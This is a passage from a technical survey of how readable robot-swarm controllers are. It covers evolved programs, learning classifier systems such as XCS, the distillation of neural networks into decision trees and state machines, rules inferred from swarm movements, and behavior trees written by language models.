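The swarm succeeded during evolution because the robots kept changing programs. In *Resilient swarm behaviors via online evolution and behavior fusion* (Neupane and Goodrich, 2024), a map of one run shows programs for picking up food clustered around the food site. Programs for dropping things also form clusters, and programs for moving to or from a place are spread along the routes. Robots that meet in these places pass on the programs that are useful there.

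The same paper attributes the single-branch programs partly to the grammar. Each action comes with a set of conditions, and specifying them all takes many integers. A string holds at most 100 integers, which leaves little room for another action.

These programs are about as simple as a controller can be, but reading them reveals very little about why the swarm behaves as it does. After an accident, an investigator could easily see that a robot had been running "pick up food", but to learn why it was running that program and not another, the investigator would have to know which robots it had met and what strings they had passed on. Neupane and Goodrich themselves list the difficulty of explaining the robots' actions as a drawback of continuous evolution.

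### Resilience, and a return to fixed programs

Continuous evolution does make the swarm resilient. In the 2024 paper, Neupane and Goodrich disturbed the robots in several ways while they were evolving. They measured "power", the highest success probability that the swarm reached within 12,000 steps, and "efficiency", which depends on how soon it had moved 80% of the items:

efficiency = 100 × (12,000 − t) / 12,000,

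where t is the step at which it reached that mark. A swarm that needs 9,000 steps has an efficiency of 25%.

Power was generally high and efficiency low, meaning that the robots could usually find a solution but took a long time to do so. Adding as many as five obstacles made little difference. Preventing the robots from exchanging strings for 1,000 to 4,000 steps hurt performance much more, as one would expect if the exchange coordinates them.

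Neupane and Goodrich developed Multi-GEESE to produce programs that keep working after evolution ends. Each robot first saves the best program it has found for each of five basic actions: exploring, moving toward something, moving away from it, picking up and dropping. A second search then arranges the saved programs in one tree and evolves the conditions that switch each one on and off.

Fixed swarms of these robots foraged better than fixed swarms from the two earlier tree-based methods and coped well with added obstacles. In larger arenas, power and efficiency fell because the robots spent more time exploring. All these tests took place in a simple grid simulation without realistic physics.

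An engineer can inspect Multi-GEESE controllers before using them, since they no longer change. But the best results came from copying the top 50 of the 100 evolved robots, so there may be 50 different trees to read. On average, only five of the robots had a tree with all five actions.

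## Learning classifier systems as rule-based controllers

GESwarm's search scores a whole list of rules at once, so the score does not show which rules contributed to it. A learning classifier system scores rules separately as the robot uses them. Each rule, called a "classifier", pairs a condition with an action. The whole population of rules forms one controller, which learns from rewards by trial and error, and an evolutionary search keeps adding new rules.

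John Holland introduced the idea of learning classifier systems in 1976 and built the first one with Judith Reitman two years later. Bull (2014) writes in *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* that Holland's later, more complex design was hard to get working and that interest declined. Interest returned after 1995, when Stewart Wilson introduced XCS, the "eXtended Classifier System", which is now the best-known design.

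Wilson's main change in XCS was to base a rule's fitness on how accurately it predicts its reward. In Holland's standard design, fitness depended on how much reward a rule brought in, so a rule that worked well in some situations and badly in others could persist because it did well on average. In XCS, a rule that correctly predicts no reward can be as fit as one that correctly predicts a large reward.

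### One decision, worked by hand

A robot might have three obstacle sensors, on the left, front and right, each reading 1 if it detects something and 0 if not. A rule's condition is then a string of three characters, where # means "don't care", so 1#0 matches both 100 and 110. In XCS, every rule also has a prediction p (the expected reward), an error ε (how far off that prediction usually is) and a fitness F.

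XCS first collects all the rules whose conditions match the current sensor readings. Then, for each action a, it averages the predictions of the matching rules that recommend a, weighted by fitness:

P(a) = Σ Fₖpₖ / Σ Fₖ.

The robot takes the action with the highest P(a), except when XCS deliberately tries something else in order to learn. Suppose learning is over and four rules remain:

| Rule | Condition | Meaning | Action | p | F |
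|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | #0# | Nothing ahead | Forward | 900 | 0.1 |
| B | 10# | Obstacle on the left, nothing ahead | Forward | 300 | 0.5 |
| C | 1## | Obstacle on the left | Turn right | 600 | 0.3 |
| D | #1# | Obstacle ahead | Turn left | 500 | 0.6 |

The robot now detects an obstacle on the left only, so the input is 100. Rules A, B and C match, which gives

P(forward) = (0.1 × 900 + 0.5 × 300) / (0.1 + 0.5) = 400,

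P(right) = (0.3 × 600) / 0.3 = 600.

The robot turns right, although two of the three matching rules recommend driving forward and one of those has the highest prediction. The number of rules recommending an action does not decide the choice, even though *XCS Classifier System with Experience Replay* (2020) describes rules that "vote" for an action. The formula takes an average, so a second rule for an action can lower that action's score. The fitness of rule C makes no difference here, because C is the only matching rule that recommends turning right.

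Rule A has a low fitness because it is too general. Driving forward earns a high reward in open space and a low one next to an obstacle, so a single prediction for both situations is often wrong. But if Rule A's fitness rose above 0.5 and nothing else changed, P(forward) would exceed 600 and the robot would drive forward, even though the text of all four rules would be the same.

### How the rules change

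After each action, XCS updates the rules that matched and recommended that action. Let R be the reward, plus a discounted share of the best P(a) in the next situation. Then

p ← p + β(R − p),

ε ← ε + β(|R − p| − ε).

The learning rate β is often 0.2. If the robot turns right and R is 1,000, the prediction of rule C rises from 600 to 680.

XCS then converts each rule's error into an accuracy, which is 1 for errors below a set tolerance and falls steeply above it. XCS moves each rule's fitness toward the rule's share of the total accuracy of all the rules just updated. If there are two such rules, with accuracies of 1 and 0.1, their fitness values move toward 0.91 and 0.09. *An algorithmic description of XCS* (Butz and Wilson, 2002) gives the whole procedure in pseudocode.

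XCS creates new rules in two ways. When no rule matches the current input, or the matching rules recommend too few different actions, it adds a rule whose condition is the input with some characters replaced by # and whose action is chosen at random. From time to time it also selects two fit parents from the rules that recommended the latest action, then recombines and mutates copies of them. The population has a maximum size, so XCS eventually has to delete rules to make room for new ones.

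XCS also merges rules. If an accurate, well-tested rule already covers every situation that a new rule with the same action covers, XCS discards the new one and counts an extra copy of the old one. This favors general rules and keeps the population smaller.

### ALECSYS and the AutonoMouse

Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti developed ALECSYS, the most widely cited robot application of learning classifier systems according to Studley's *Learning Classifier Systems for Multi-objective Robot Control*. ALECSYS was based on Holland's older design and had a problem that XCS later addressed. Rules that suited one situation but not another fluctuated in strength, so the robot used them too often where they were wrong and too rarely where they were right. Dorigo and Colombetti added a mutation that makes such rules more specific by replacing some of their "don't care" symbols with 0 or 1.

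ALECSYS consists of several classifier systems. Some learn one behavior each, and others learn to switch between these behaviors. Dorigo and Colombetti tested it on the AutonoMouse, a small robot with binary inputs, such as whether a light is in front of one of its eyes. Each of its two motors had four commands (one step back, stay, one step forward, two steps forward), for 16 actions in total. *Alecsys and the AutonoMouse* (Dorigo, 1995) reports that the robot learned to approach a light despite noise and deliberate "lesions". Patel, Colombetti and Dorigo (1995) applied ALECSYS to the movements of a simulated industrial arm.

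The learning required a lot of human preparation. Dorigo and Colombetti (1994), in *Robot shaping*, found that results were best when both the architecture and the training matched the structure of the behavior to be learned, so someone had to work out that structure first. The division into behaviors helps a reader see which part of the controller was in charge at a given moment, but as with Chocolate's modules, this readability comes from people rather than the search. Each part still contains a population of overlapping rules.

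### The LinuxBot experiments

A group at the University of the West of England used a larger robot, the LinuxBot, which is about 30 centimeters across. Studley describes a first experiment by Jacob Hurst, Larry Bull and Chris Melhuish in which the robot learned to avoid obstacles with ZCS, a simpler system that Wilson had published a year before XCS. The robot had the same three obstacle sensors as in the example above and could turn left, go forward or turn right. The task had only eight possible inputs and three actions, so a plain table of expected rewards would have needed only 24 numbers.

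In *TCS learning classifier system controller on a real robot*, Hurst, Bull and Melhuish introduced the Temporal Classifier System (TCS), an extension of ZCS for sensors with continuous readings. The robot continues an action while all the rules that led to it still match the sensor readings. When some no longer match, the system uses the rules' strengths to decide whether to stop the action. The rules therefore determine both which action the robot takes and how long it lasts.

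Studley combined TCS with XCS to make X-TCS and compared it with TCS in a square arena, 2.7 meters on each side, with a lamp at one end. In the easier task, the robot had to reach a particular floor tile within 30 seconds. Both systems learned to do this. TCS averaged 0.29 failures per success, and X-TCS averaged 0.16.

The harder task had two goal tiles, and an internal "energy level" determined which one was correct. TCS never became reliable, even in runs of 1,000 trials that took about 20 hours each. Studley suspected poor parameter settings, but estimated that a parameter search as thorough as the one in simulation would take the robot 25 years. With X-TCS, the robot in most runs went to the correct tile every time after about 20 trials, or 40 minutes, although it often took a slow route.

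Studley suggests that the TCS rules may have been too general, because X-TCS used more actions to reach the goal. The evidence for this is weak, since the averages in the one-goal task were 11.3 and 12.4 actions and Studley's test found no significant difference. This should be easier to check with rules than with a neural network, because a reader can see how wide each condition is. But there could be many rules to read, up to 600 in the one-goal task and 2,000 in the other, counting copies.

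### Few robots, and hardly any groups

Classifier systems have few applications in robotics. Hurst and colleagues and Studley both noted that they had rarely been tried on physical robots. *A Cognitive Architecture Based on a Learning Classifier System with Spiking Classifiers* (2015) describes their record in robotics as strong and names TCS as perhaps the most popular choice, but the examples it lists involve single robots and arms. For tasks that require a chain of decisions with continuous actions, *Self Organizing Classifiers and Niched Fitness* (2018) identifies only two applications, one with a robot in a corridor and the other in a noisy empty room.

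Recent research has gone in other directions. *X-KAN* (2025) and *Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators* (2026), for example, use rules to approximate mathematical functions.

Studies with several learners at once tend to use simulation. *Efficient Use of heuristics for accelerating XCS-based Policy Learning in Markov Games* (2020) applies XCS to games in which the players' choices affect one another's rewards. If every robot in a swarm learned separately, the swarm's rules would be much harder to read than a single robot's, since 20 robots with Studley's limit of 2,000 rules each could hold 40,000 in total.

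### Readable rules and a readable rule set

A paper in *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) calls learning classifier systems "highly interpretable" because every prediction can be traced back to specific rules. That is correct, and a neural network's predictions can't be traced in this way. In the four-rule example, a reader can also see immediately that the right-hand sensor has no effect, because every condition has # in that position.

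However, tracing a decision usually leads to several rules, and their text does not determine the decision. The appendix of *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (2024), which simulates a society of agents, has an example of four matching rules in nearly plain English. Two apply when risk is low and two when the other agent is of the type "Health". In each pair, one rule recommends "Wear" and the other recommends the opposite. The example gives the fitness of each rule but not its predicted reward, so a reader cannot work out from it what the agent will do.

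XCS learns the consequences of every action, including bad ones, so a well-trained population may contain the rule "if there is an obstacle ahead, go forward" with a high fitness and a prediction of zero. This means that the predicted reward for going forward is zero, but a reader who skips the numbers will take the rule for an instruction.

Continued learning also makes accidents harder to investigate. In a robot that never stops learning, as Studley wanted, the fitness values at the time of an accident may be gone an hour later. An investigator would need a saved copy of the population as well as a log of the sensor readings.

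Sensor bits can be hard to interpret. In experiments that Studley summarizes, Katagami and Yamada let a person steer a robot by joystick and turned their choices into XCS rules. Each rule's condition had 16 bits, eight for proximity and eight for light. The robot performed better when the operator watched video from the robot than when they saw the sensor data. This suggests that people find it difficult to picture a situation from the bits the rules refer to, although the experiments did not test how well people read the rules.

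### Rule compaction

Rule compaction reduces a trained population of rules to a smaller set that should behave the same way. A simple method ranks the rules, for instance by fitness, and adds them one at a time until the smaller set performs about as well as the full population. It then removes any rule whose absence makes no difference.

Removing rules is risky because they affect each other's influence. In the example, rule B looks useless. It recommends going forward, and whenever it matches, the robot turns right. But it is the rule that holds down the score for going forward:

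| Input (left, front, right) | All four rules | Without rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 000 or 001 | Forward | Forward |
| 100 or 101 | Turn right | Forward |
| 010 or 011 | Turn left | Turn left |
| 110 or 111 | Turn right | Turn right |

Deleting B changes the action for two of the eight inputs. The resulting loss of accuracy depends on how often those two inputs occur, so there is no general figure for it. A small average loss can also hide a serious one. If the robot spends 98% of its time in other situations, a test on recorded data would show 98% agreement, even though the remaining 2% are all cases with an obstacle close by.

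Rewriting the rules can work better than deleting them. This ordered list reproduces all eight decisions without any numbers:

1. If there is an obstacle on the left, turn right.
2. Otherwise, if there is an obstacle ahead, turn left.
3. Otherwise, go forward.

The list also makes it obvious that the robot has a flaw: when there are obstacles on both sides and a clear path ahead, it turns right, toward an obstacle. Finding this flaw in the original population takes arithmetic. However, the list omits the predictions and errors that XCS needs to keep learning, so an engineer would keep the full population for training and use the list only for reading.

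With binary sensors, software can check that a compact rule set is equivalent to the original by trying every input. Even the 16 bits of Katagami and Yamada's robot allow only 65,536 inputs. Continuous sensors rule this out, so engineers have to test a sample of situations. The sample should include some situations from runs with the compact set, because one changed action can take the robot somewhere the original never went.

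### Intervals and networks in place of bits

Continuous sensors also make each rule harder to read. In Studley's robot, a condition gives a range for each of three light sensors, such as 0.31 to 0.58 on the left, 0.22 to 0.74 in front and 0.20 to 0.45 on the right. The numbers represent the sensors' electrical resistance, so a reader has to know whether a high value means bright or dark. Readers also have difficulty seeing where hundreds of such ranges overlap.

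Conditions that set a range for each sensor cannot compare one sensor with another. The system therefore has to approximate a short, natural rule such as "go forward if the front is brightest" with many separate ranges. Studley points out that a robot that has learned a task at noon might have to relearn it at dusk, when the light is dimmer.

More flexible rules can solve this problem, but they are less readable. In XCSF, a version of XCS for approximating functions, each rule uses a linear formula to compute its prediction from the input, instead of storing a fixed prediction. *X-KAN* replaces the formula with a small neural network. Hurst and Bull put a neural network into each rule of a robot controller and let evolution add or remove nodes. *A Spiking Neural Learning Classifier System* (2012) uses networks whose units communicate in pulses.

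Such a system may need fewer rules, because each can cover a more complicated set of situations. But when a network replaces the condition, the rule has no "don't care" symbols to show which sensors matter. As with Arlequin's state machines, a reader can still see which parts were active, but not what happens inside them.

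## Extracting readable controllers from neural networks and from observed behavior

Engineers can let the search produce whichever neural network works best, then translate it into a readable controller. One method, distillation, trains a simpler controller to imitate the network. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the percentage of situations in which the simpler controller chooses the same action as the network. Other methods turn a network's memory into a state machine, or infer a readable controller from the robots' movements alone.

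### From a network to a decision tree

The copy is often a decision tree, a flowchart of comparisons such as "is the obstacle closer than 10 centimeters?" that ends in an action. A decision tree is simpler than a behavior tree because it has no ticks or return values.

The obvious approach is to record the network controlling the robot and train the tree on the recordings. But one wrong action by the tree can put the robot in a situation the recordings don't cover, where the tree is likely to make another mistake.

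Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, addressed this problem with an algorithm called VIPER:

1. Run the network and record each situation and the action it chooses.
2. Train a decision tree on these records.
3. Run the tree, and look up what the network would have done in every situation the tree reaches.
4. Add these answers to the records, draw a new training set in which situations with costly mistakes appear more often, and train a new tree.
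5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then keep the tree that does best in separate test runs.

The repeated lookups come from an older method, DAgger. The weighting in step 4 is new. The weight of a situation s is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect if the robot takes action a now and the network takes over afterwards, and V(s) is the same quantity for the network's own choice. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst possible mistake. On open floor, three actions might lead to rewards of 100, 99 and 98, for a weight of 2. At the top of a staircase they might lead to 100, 95 and 0, for a weight of 100, so VIPER would draw the staircase 50 times as often as an equally common stretch of floor.

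An example adapted from Bastani and colleagues shows why agreement with the original network is a poor target on its own. A robot starts in the middle of a long corridor. A side exit near the left end leads to a large reward, and the right end leads to a slightly smaller one. The network goes left and takes the exit. A copy that always goes left agrees with the network at every step but one, yet misses the exit and earns nothing, while a copy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but earns nearly the full reward.

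In the video game Pong, the weighting made the trees much smaller. The table shows the smallest tree that reached each score, where the maximum score is 21.

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER needed six times as many nodes to gain the last point. The tree also had an easier job than the network because it received the positions and movements of the ball and paddle as numbers, while the network played from screen images. For a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree scored 4,014 compared with the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes, far too many for anyone to understand.

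*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. Distillation also produces poor controllers when no tree of a reasonable size can closely approximate the network. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) therefore trains the tree on the task itself instead of on a trained network's outputs. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) keeps distillation but prunes the resulting tree in stages, so a reader can follow how the large tree became a small one.

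### Distilling a whole team

In a team of robots, a tree that works well when the other robots run networks may work badly when they run trees. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of extending VIPER to teams. The simpler one, IVIPER, trains each robot's tree separately while the others still run their networks. MAVIPER trains the trees together. It collects data from runs in which every robot uses a tree, and grows the trees in turn, one level at a time. While growing one tree, it predicts what the others will do once they are complete, and drops situations in which too few of them would choose the right action, because a correct move by one robot is of little use there if its partners get theirs wrong.

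In one test, two defenders had to cover two targets, only one of which was real, against an opponent that was not told which. IVIPER's separately trained defenders both focused mainly on the real target, while MAVIPER's each focused on a different target, as the task requires. With trees at most four levels deep, MAVIPER's defenders had a success rate 44 percentage points higher than IVIPER's against a range of opponents.

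MAVIPER's joint training is slow. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) introduced HYDRAVIPER, which coordinates the trees through their training data instead. It weights each situation by how much the robots' joint choice matters to the team, then trains each tree separately on the same weighted data. It matched the performance of the best earlier methods in much less time, on both standard coordination tasks and simulated traffic lights.

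These methods give every agent its own tree. For a swarm with one shared controller, a reader would need to read only one tree, but any mistake in it would affect every robot.

The trees can still be very large. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) distilled the networks of five simulated drones that exchange messages while searching a 20-by-20 grid for three targets. The resulting trees reached a fidelity of 97.9% with 15 levels and about 1,800 comparisons per drone. Any single decision takes at most 15 comparisons, but the whole tree is too large to read. Trees with ten levels had a fidelity of only 91.2%.

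Much of the trees' fidelity came from inputs that people had designed. Trees that used only the 14 numbers the drones observe agreed with the networks 78.2% of the time. Farooq and Iqbal added quantities such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones within range. These inputs also make the trees easier to read, for the same reason that named modules make a state machine easier to read. For an audit, Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting only the branches that lead to likely collisions, which have 8 to 15 nodes.

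### From a network with memory to a state machine

A decision tree of this kind has no memory, so it suits networks that respond only to current readings. A recurrent network also uses a list of numbers carried over from the previous step. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, turned such networks into state machines in which each state stands for one action.

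The networks in their main experiments play Atari video games and have a memory of 32 numbers. Since these numbers vary continuously, the memory almost never holds exactly the same values twice. The researchers therefore trained a second, small network to translate the memory into a code of 64 or 128 digits, each −1, 0 or 1, and back. They did the same for what the network extracts from the screen. They inserted both translators into the original network and, where the score dropped, trained the combined network to match the original's choices.

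After that, every distinct memory code counts as a state. The researchers ran the network, recorded which code followed which, and put the results in a table. A standard algorithm then merged states that are interchangeable, meaning that the same observations always lead to the same actions from either one. These are the results for one choice of code lengths:

| Game | Network's score | States before merging | States after merging | Machine's score |
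|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 373 | 3 | 21 |
| Bowling | 60 | 49 | 33 | 60 |
| Boxing | 100 | 2,621 | 14 | 100 |
| Breakout | 773 | 1,888 | 8 | 415 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,625 | 12 | 1,235 |

The machine for Bowling ignores the screen and makes a fixed series of moves, which Koul and colleagues had not been able to tell by watching it play. In Breakout, the player has to press a button to continue after clearing the first board. The original network does this, but the machine extracted from it waits until time runs out. This situation is so rare that it had little effect on the translators' training.

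A small machine can also be hard to understand. Merging depends only on what the states do, so one state may cover scenes that look completely different to a person. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020) therefore starts from the large machines and simplifies only the drawing, for example by replacing a long chain of states that has no branches with a single arrow. The reader then sees only the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation.

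One of the unmerged Pong machines had 383 states and no decision points, so it played a perfect game without using the screen. Koul and colleagues had instead concluded from the three-state machine that the network reacts to the screen and needs no memory. Danesh and colleagues could remove every decision point without lowering the score in all seven Atari games they studied.

Both explanations fit because these games involve no chance, so the same moves always produce the same images. Reacting to each image therefore looks identical to replaying a memorized series of moves. In a robot arena with random starting positions, the memorized series would soon fail. The machines for balancing a pole on a cart did keep a few decision points, which the researchers could interpret. But a machine for landing a spacecraft, a less predictable task, still had 184 decision points after simplification.

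### Automata from Boolean network robots

Some robot controllers, such as Boolean networks, have discrete states from the start. Each node in a Boolean network is either on or off, and a table determines its next value from the values of other nodes. In *Extracting FSA Descriptions of Robot Behaviours*, Matteini extracted state machines, or finite-state automata, from evolved Boolean networks that controlled single simulated robots.

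The software records the network during a run and treats each combination of on and off nodes as a state. It then removes states that change neither the inputs nor the outputs, and combines repeating cycles and chains of states with the same output. For a robot that avoids obstacles in a corridor, this reduced the state diagram from 38 states to five, plus a starting point. The diagram also showed that the network alternated quickly between turning and driving straight to make up for turns that were too sharp, since it could only switch each wheel on or off.

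Matteini then put the extracted machines in control of the robot. With the machine for obstacle avoidance, the robot got past the first obstacle at best and sometimes drove in circles. The robot's four obstacle inputs have 16 possible combinations, any of which may occur in any state, and the recorded runs covered only some of them. Even combining six runs was not enough.

A second machine did better than the network it came from. The robot had to switch on its lights when colored bands on the floor appeared in the right order. There were only six situations to cover, and Matteini had ten recorded runs. Under the original network, the lights flickered before they settled, and one of the simplifying steps removed the flicker. The machine was therefore not a faithful copy of the network, even though it performed better.

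Matteini warns that such a machine describes how the robot behaved in a particular environment, and that the robot may behave differently elsewhere. The obstacle-avoidance diagram does not show which situations it leaves out.

### Rebuilding a flying swarm by hand

People can also study an evolved network and write a new controller based on what they learn. *Reverse-engineering of Artificially Evolved Controllers for Swarms of Robots* (Hauert, Zufferey and Floreano, 2009) describes doing this for 20 simulated fixed-wing aircraft that form a wireless link between a base and a person somewhere to the north. The aircraft have no satellite positioning. Each network has three inputs: a compass heading, the number of relay steps to the base, and the number of relay steps to the person. Its only output is how sharply to turn.

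The researchers watched the whole swarm and also plotted the path of a single aircraft for different numbers of relay steps to the base. They identified five behaviors:

1. The aircraft always turn in the same direction, but vary how sharply they turn with their heading, so their circles drift.
2. When connected to the base, they drift away from it.
3. When disconnected, they drift back.
4. Their average turn is different in these two cases, which moves the whole chain sideways across the search area.
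5. When connected to both the base and the person, they circle on the spot as tightly as they can.

The hand-written version needs only the heading and two yes-or-no facts, whether the aircraft is connected to the base and whether it is connected to the person. To drift north, it flies the northward half of each circle with a large radius r₂ and the other half with a small radius r₁. It gains 2r₂ meters on the first half and loses 2r₁ on the second, over a path of π(r₁ + r₂) meters. At a flying speed v, its average speed northward is therefore

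v′ = 2v(r₂ − r₁) / (π(r₁ + r₂)).

Hauert and colleagues used radii of 16 and 25 meters for a search area of 500 by 500 meters. With these radii, an aircraft flying at 10 meters per second moves north at about 1.4 meters per second. For the way back they used radii of 23 and 25 meters, which gives less than 0.3 meters per second.

The new controller deliberately changes how the chain moves. The evolved chain swings around the base like the hand of a clock, while the rebuilt one moves sideways as a whole. The sideways motion suited a new scenario in which rescuers lay out a row of radio beacons along a road. Because the flight paths are simple, the researchers could calculate the swarm's coverage from the four radii and choose radii to meet a target. In simulation, the coverage matched the target for five search areas.

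In 100 further simulated trials on the 500-meter square, the swarm found every person. Once it had made contact, the median chance that a data packet arrived was 81%. The links were intermittent because the aircraft flew near the limit of their radio range, but all lasted to the end of the trial.

Hauert and colleagues did not run the evolved network in the new scenario, so their results do not show whether the rebuilt controller performs better or worse than the network. But because the rebuilt controller replaces the network, readers do not have to worry about how closely the two match. They can also predict part of the collective behavior from a short formula, which is rare for an evolved swarm. Rebuilding the controller depended on people recognizing five separable behaviors in a network with only four hidden nodes.

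### Inferring rules from the swarm's movements

When nobody has access to the controller, as with a school of fish or someone else's robots, its rules have to be inferred from movements alone. Alharthi, Abdallah and Hauert (2022) tested how well software can do this in *Automatic Extraction of Understandable Controllers from Video Observations of Swarm behaviors*. They generated 100 random behavior trees, ran each one on 20 simulated robots for 100 seconds, and gave the software only the robots' paths.

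Every tree was a sequence of three actions chosen from nine, which included moving toward neighbors, avoiding collisions with them, moving randomly and heading northeast. The software used genetic programming to find a tree whose swarm moved in a similar way. It compared swarms on eight measures, including the position of the swarm's center, its radius and the average distance between nearest neighbors.

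It recovered 75 of the 100 trees exactly. Of the rest, 18 were fairly similar to the original and seven were not, but every one had at least one correct action. Longer trees were harder:

| Actions in the tree | Exact recoveries out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 75 |
| 4 | 70 |
| 5 | 57 |
| 6 | 43 |

The software's most common mistake involved random motion, which occurred in 37 of the three-action trees. The software missed it in 22 of them, and in 18 of those 22 it chose collision avoidance ("separation") instead. Alharthi and colleagues explain that a robot that is drawn toward its neighbors and also avoids them moves back and forth, which looks random.

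The likely reason is that some wrong trees scored as well as the right one, in which case a longer search with the same eight measures would not help. The search was probably long enough, because it had room for 1,500 candidates (50 trees in each of 30 generations), and there are only 165 possible trees with three actions if the order of the actions does not matter.

The two rules would have different effects in other circumstances. A robot without neighbors would still wander under the random rule but would have nothing to avoid under the separation rule, and adding robots to the arena would strengthen only the effect of the separation rule. An observer who can intervene could distinguish the rules by removing a robot from the group. Someone with only a recording of a dense swarm may be unable to tell them apart, and could badly misjudge how the swarm would behave if it spread out.

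The test was also easier than a real case. The hidden trees were built from the same list of nine actions that the software used, and the software simulated them with the same robots in the same arena. With real fish, nobody knows whether the right rule is on the list.

### When the copy is not the controller that runs

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a distilled tree to explain the original controller's behavior. The original controller still controls the robot, so the explanation's accuracy depends on how closely the tree matches that behavior.

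A copy with 99% fidelity is still likely to disagree with the network at some point, because a robot makes many decisions. Suppose that at every step each robot has a 1% chance of meeting a situation in which the copy and the network disagree, independently of other steps and robots. The chance that N robots get through t steps without a disagreement is then 0.99 to the power of N × t.

| Steps | 1 robot | 5 robots | 20 robots |
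|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 10 | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.7% | about 2 in a billion |

At ten steps per second, at least one disagreement is more likely than not within seven seconds for one robot and within half a second for 20. The two-minute missions with 20 e-pucks described earlier would produce 240 disagreements on average.

The independence assumption is unrealistic. A robot may stay in the same confusing situation for many steps, so disagreements cluster, and runs without any are more common than the table indicates. Robots with identical controllers also share the same weaknesses, so a crowded area can cause disagreements in several robots at once. In the drone experiment, 68% of the disagreements occurred when a drone had at least three others within communication range.

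A disagreement also need not affect the outcome. With a fidelity of 97.9%, five drones should produce about 21 disagreements in a full run of 200 steps. Farooq and Iqbal derive a worst-case limit by assuming that any disagreement could cause a collision. It adds 200 × 0.021 = 4.2 to the collision probability, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. They therefore compared a probabilistic model of the trees with 10,000 simulated runs of the original networks:

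| Outcome | Model of the trees | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| The team reaches at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| The team reaches all three targets | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The collision rates are close partly because only 7% of the disagreements happened within two cells of another drone. The difference is larger for reaching all three targets, which takes a longer chain of good decisions.

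Many errors disappear because the robot keeps sensing and correcting its course. Suppose that each disagreement pushes a robot 5 millimeters to the left of its path, and that its steering removes 10% of the remaining offset at every step. With disagreements in 1% of steps, the average offset is

0.01 × 5 / 0.1 = 0.5 millimeters,

no matter how long the mission lasts. Without the correction, the 12 disagreements expected in two minutes would add up to 60 millimeters.

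Errors persist when the robot cannot undo an action, as with the missed exit in the corridor, or when it never gets another cue, as with the button in Breakout. Memory can also prolong errors, because a copy that enters the wrong state may keep behaving differently even after its sensor readings match the original's again.

Engineers can avoid the problem by letting the copy control the robot, as Milani and colleagues intend for their trees. People then read the same program that the robot runs, but the copy may have faults of its own. Bastani and colleagues distilled a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong, and it played perfectly in 50 test games. Software that checks every case then found that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. The original network did not have this fault. The researchers added one node at the top of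 the tree to handle this case, and the software proved that the repaired tree never loses.

If the network stays in control, an accident investigator can at least feed the logged sensor readings to both the network and the tree and check whether they choose the same action. If they don't, the tree cannot explain the network's action at that moment. A match is weaker evidence, because the two may have chosen the same action for different reasons. The investigator can test for this by changing one reading at a time, such as the distance to the nearest robot, and checking whether both controllers switch actions at the same value.

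## Controllers written by language models

A large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text and code, can write a behavior tree, a state machine or a program from a description of the mission in ordinary words. Unlike all the methods described so far, it needs neither a fitness function to guide a search nor an existing controller to copy.

How much of a controller people can read depends on when the language model runs. The model can write the controller once, before the robots start. It can also rewrite the controller during the mission, so the robots may no longer be running the program that an engineer inspected beforehand. Or it can choose each robot's actions itself during the mission, which leaves a reader with a prompt and the model's weights but no controller. *LLM2Swarm* (2024), an early exploration of language models in robot swarms, calls this last arrangement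 "direct integration".

Many of the experiments below used small or older models, so their failure rates don't indicate how often the best models of late 2026 would fail.

### From a command to a checked behavior tree

Majeed and Majid (2026), in *CommandSwarm*, built a complete path from a spoken or typed command to a running swarm:

1. A translation model turns the command into an English sentence.
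2. A safety classifier rejects commands that are unsafe or have nothing to do with the swarm's work.
3. A language model receives the command, a list of every permitted action and condition, and an outline of the required format. It returns a behavior tree written in XML, a text format with nested tags.
4. A parser, which is an ordinary program, checks that the text is well formed, has the required parts and uses only nodes from the list. If it finds a fault, nothing runs.
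5. A simulator executes the tree.

One test command is for the robots to wander until they detect a target, then approach it and turn red. Majeed and Majid compared eleven open models with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters, compressed to run on modest hardware. They picked one of the best, Falcon3-Instruct-10B, and trained it further on 2,063 synthetic pairs of commands and trees. The table shows its results on 50 new commands. BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how many short word sequences a generated tree shares with a reference tree.

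| Examples in the prompt | Accepted by the parser, before training | After | BLEU, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72% | 0.267 | 0.663 |
| One | 86% | 92% | 0.765 | 0.805 |
| Two | 94% | 98% | 0.761 | 0.777 |

A single example raised the untrained model from 0% to 86%, so its main problem was probably that it did not know the format.

Neither measure shows whether the robots would do the job. Majeed and Majid did not score the trees on the tasks, and they acknowledge that a tree can pass the parser and still be wrong. In the hand-written tree described earlier for gathering around a black spot, for example, a model could move the exploration branch from the far right to the far left. The parser would accept the tree, and much of its text would still match the reference, but the robots would wander for the entire mission because exploration always returns "running".

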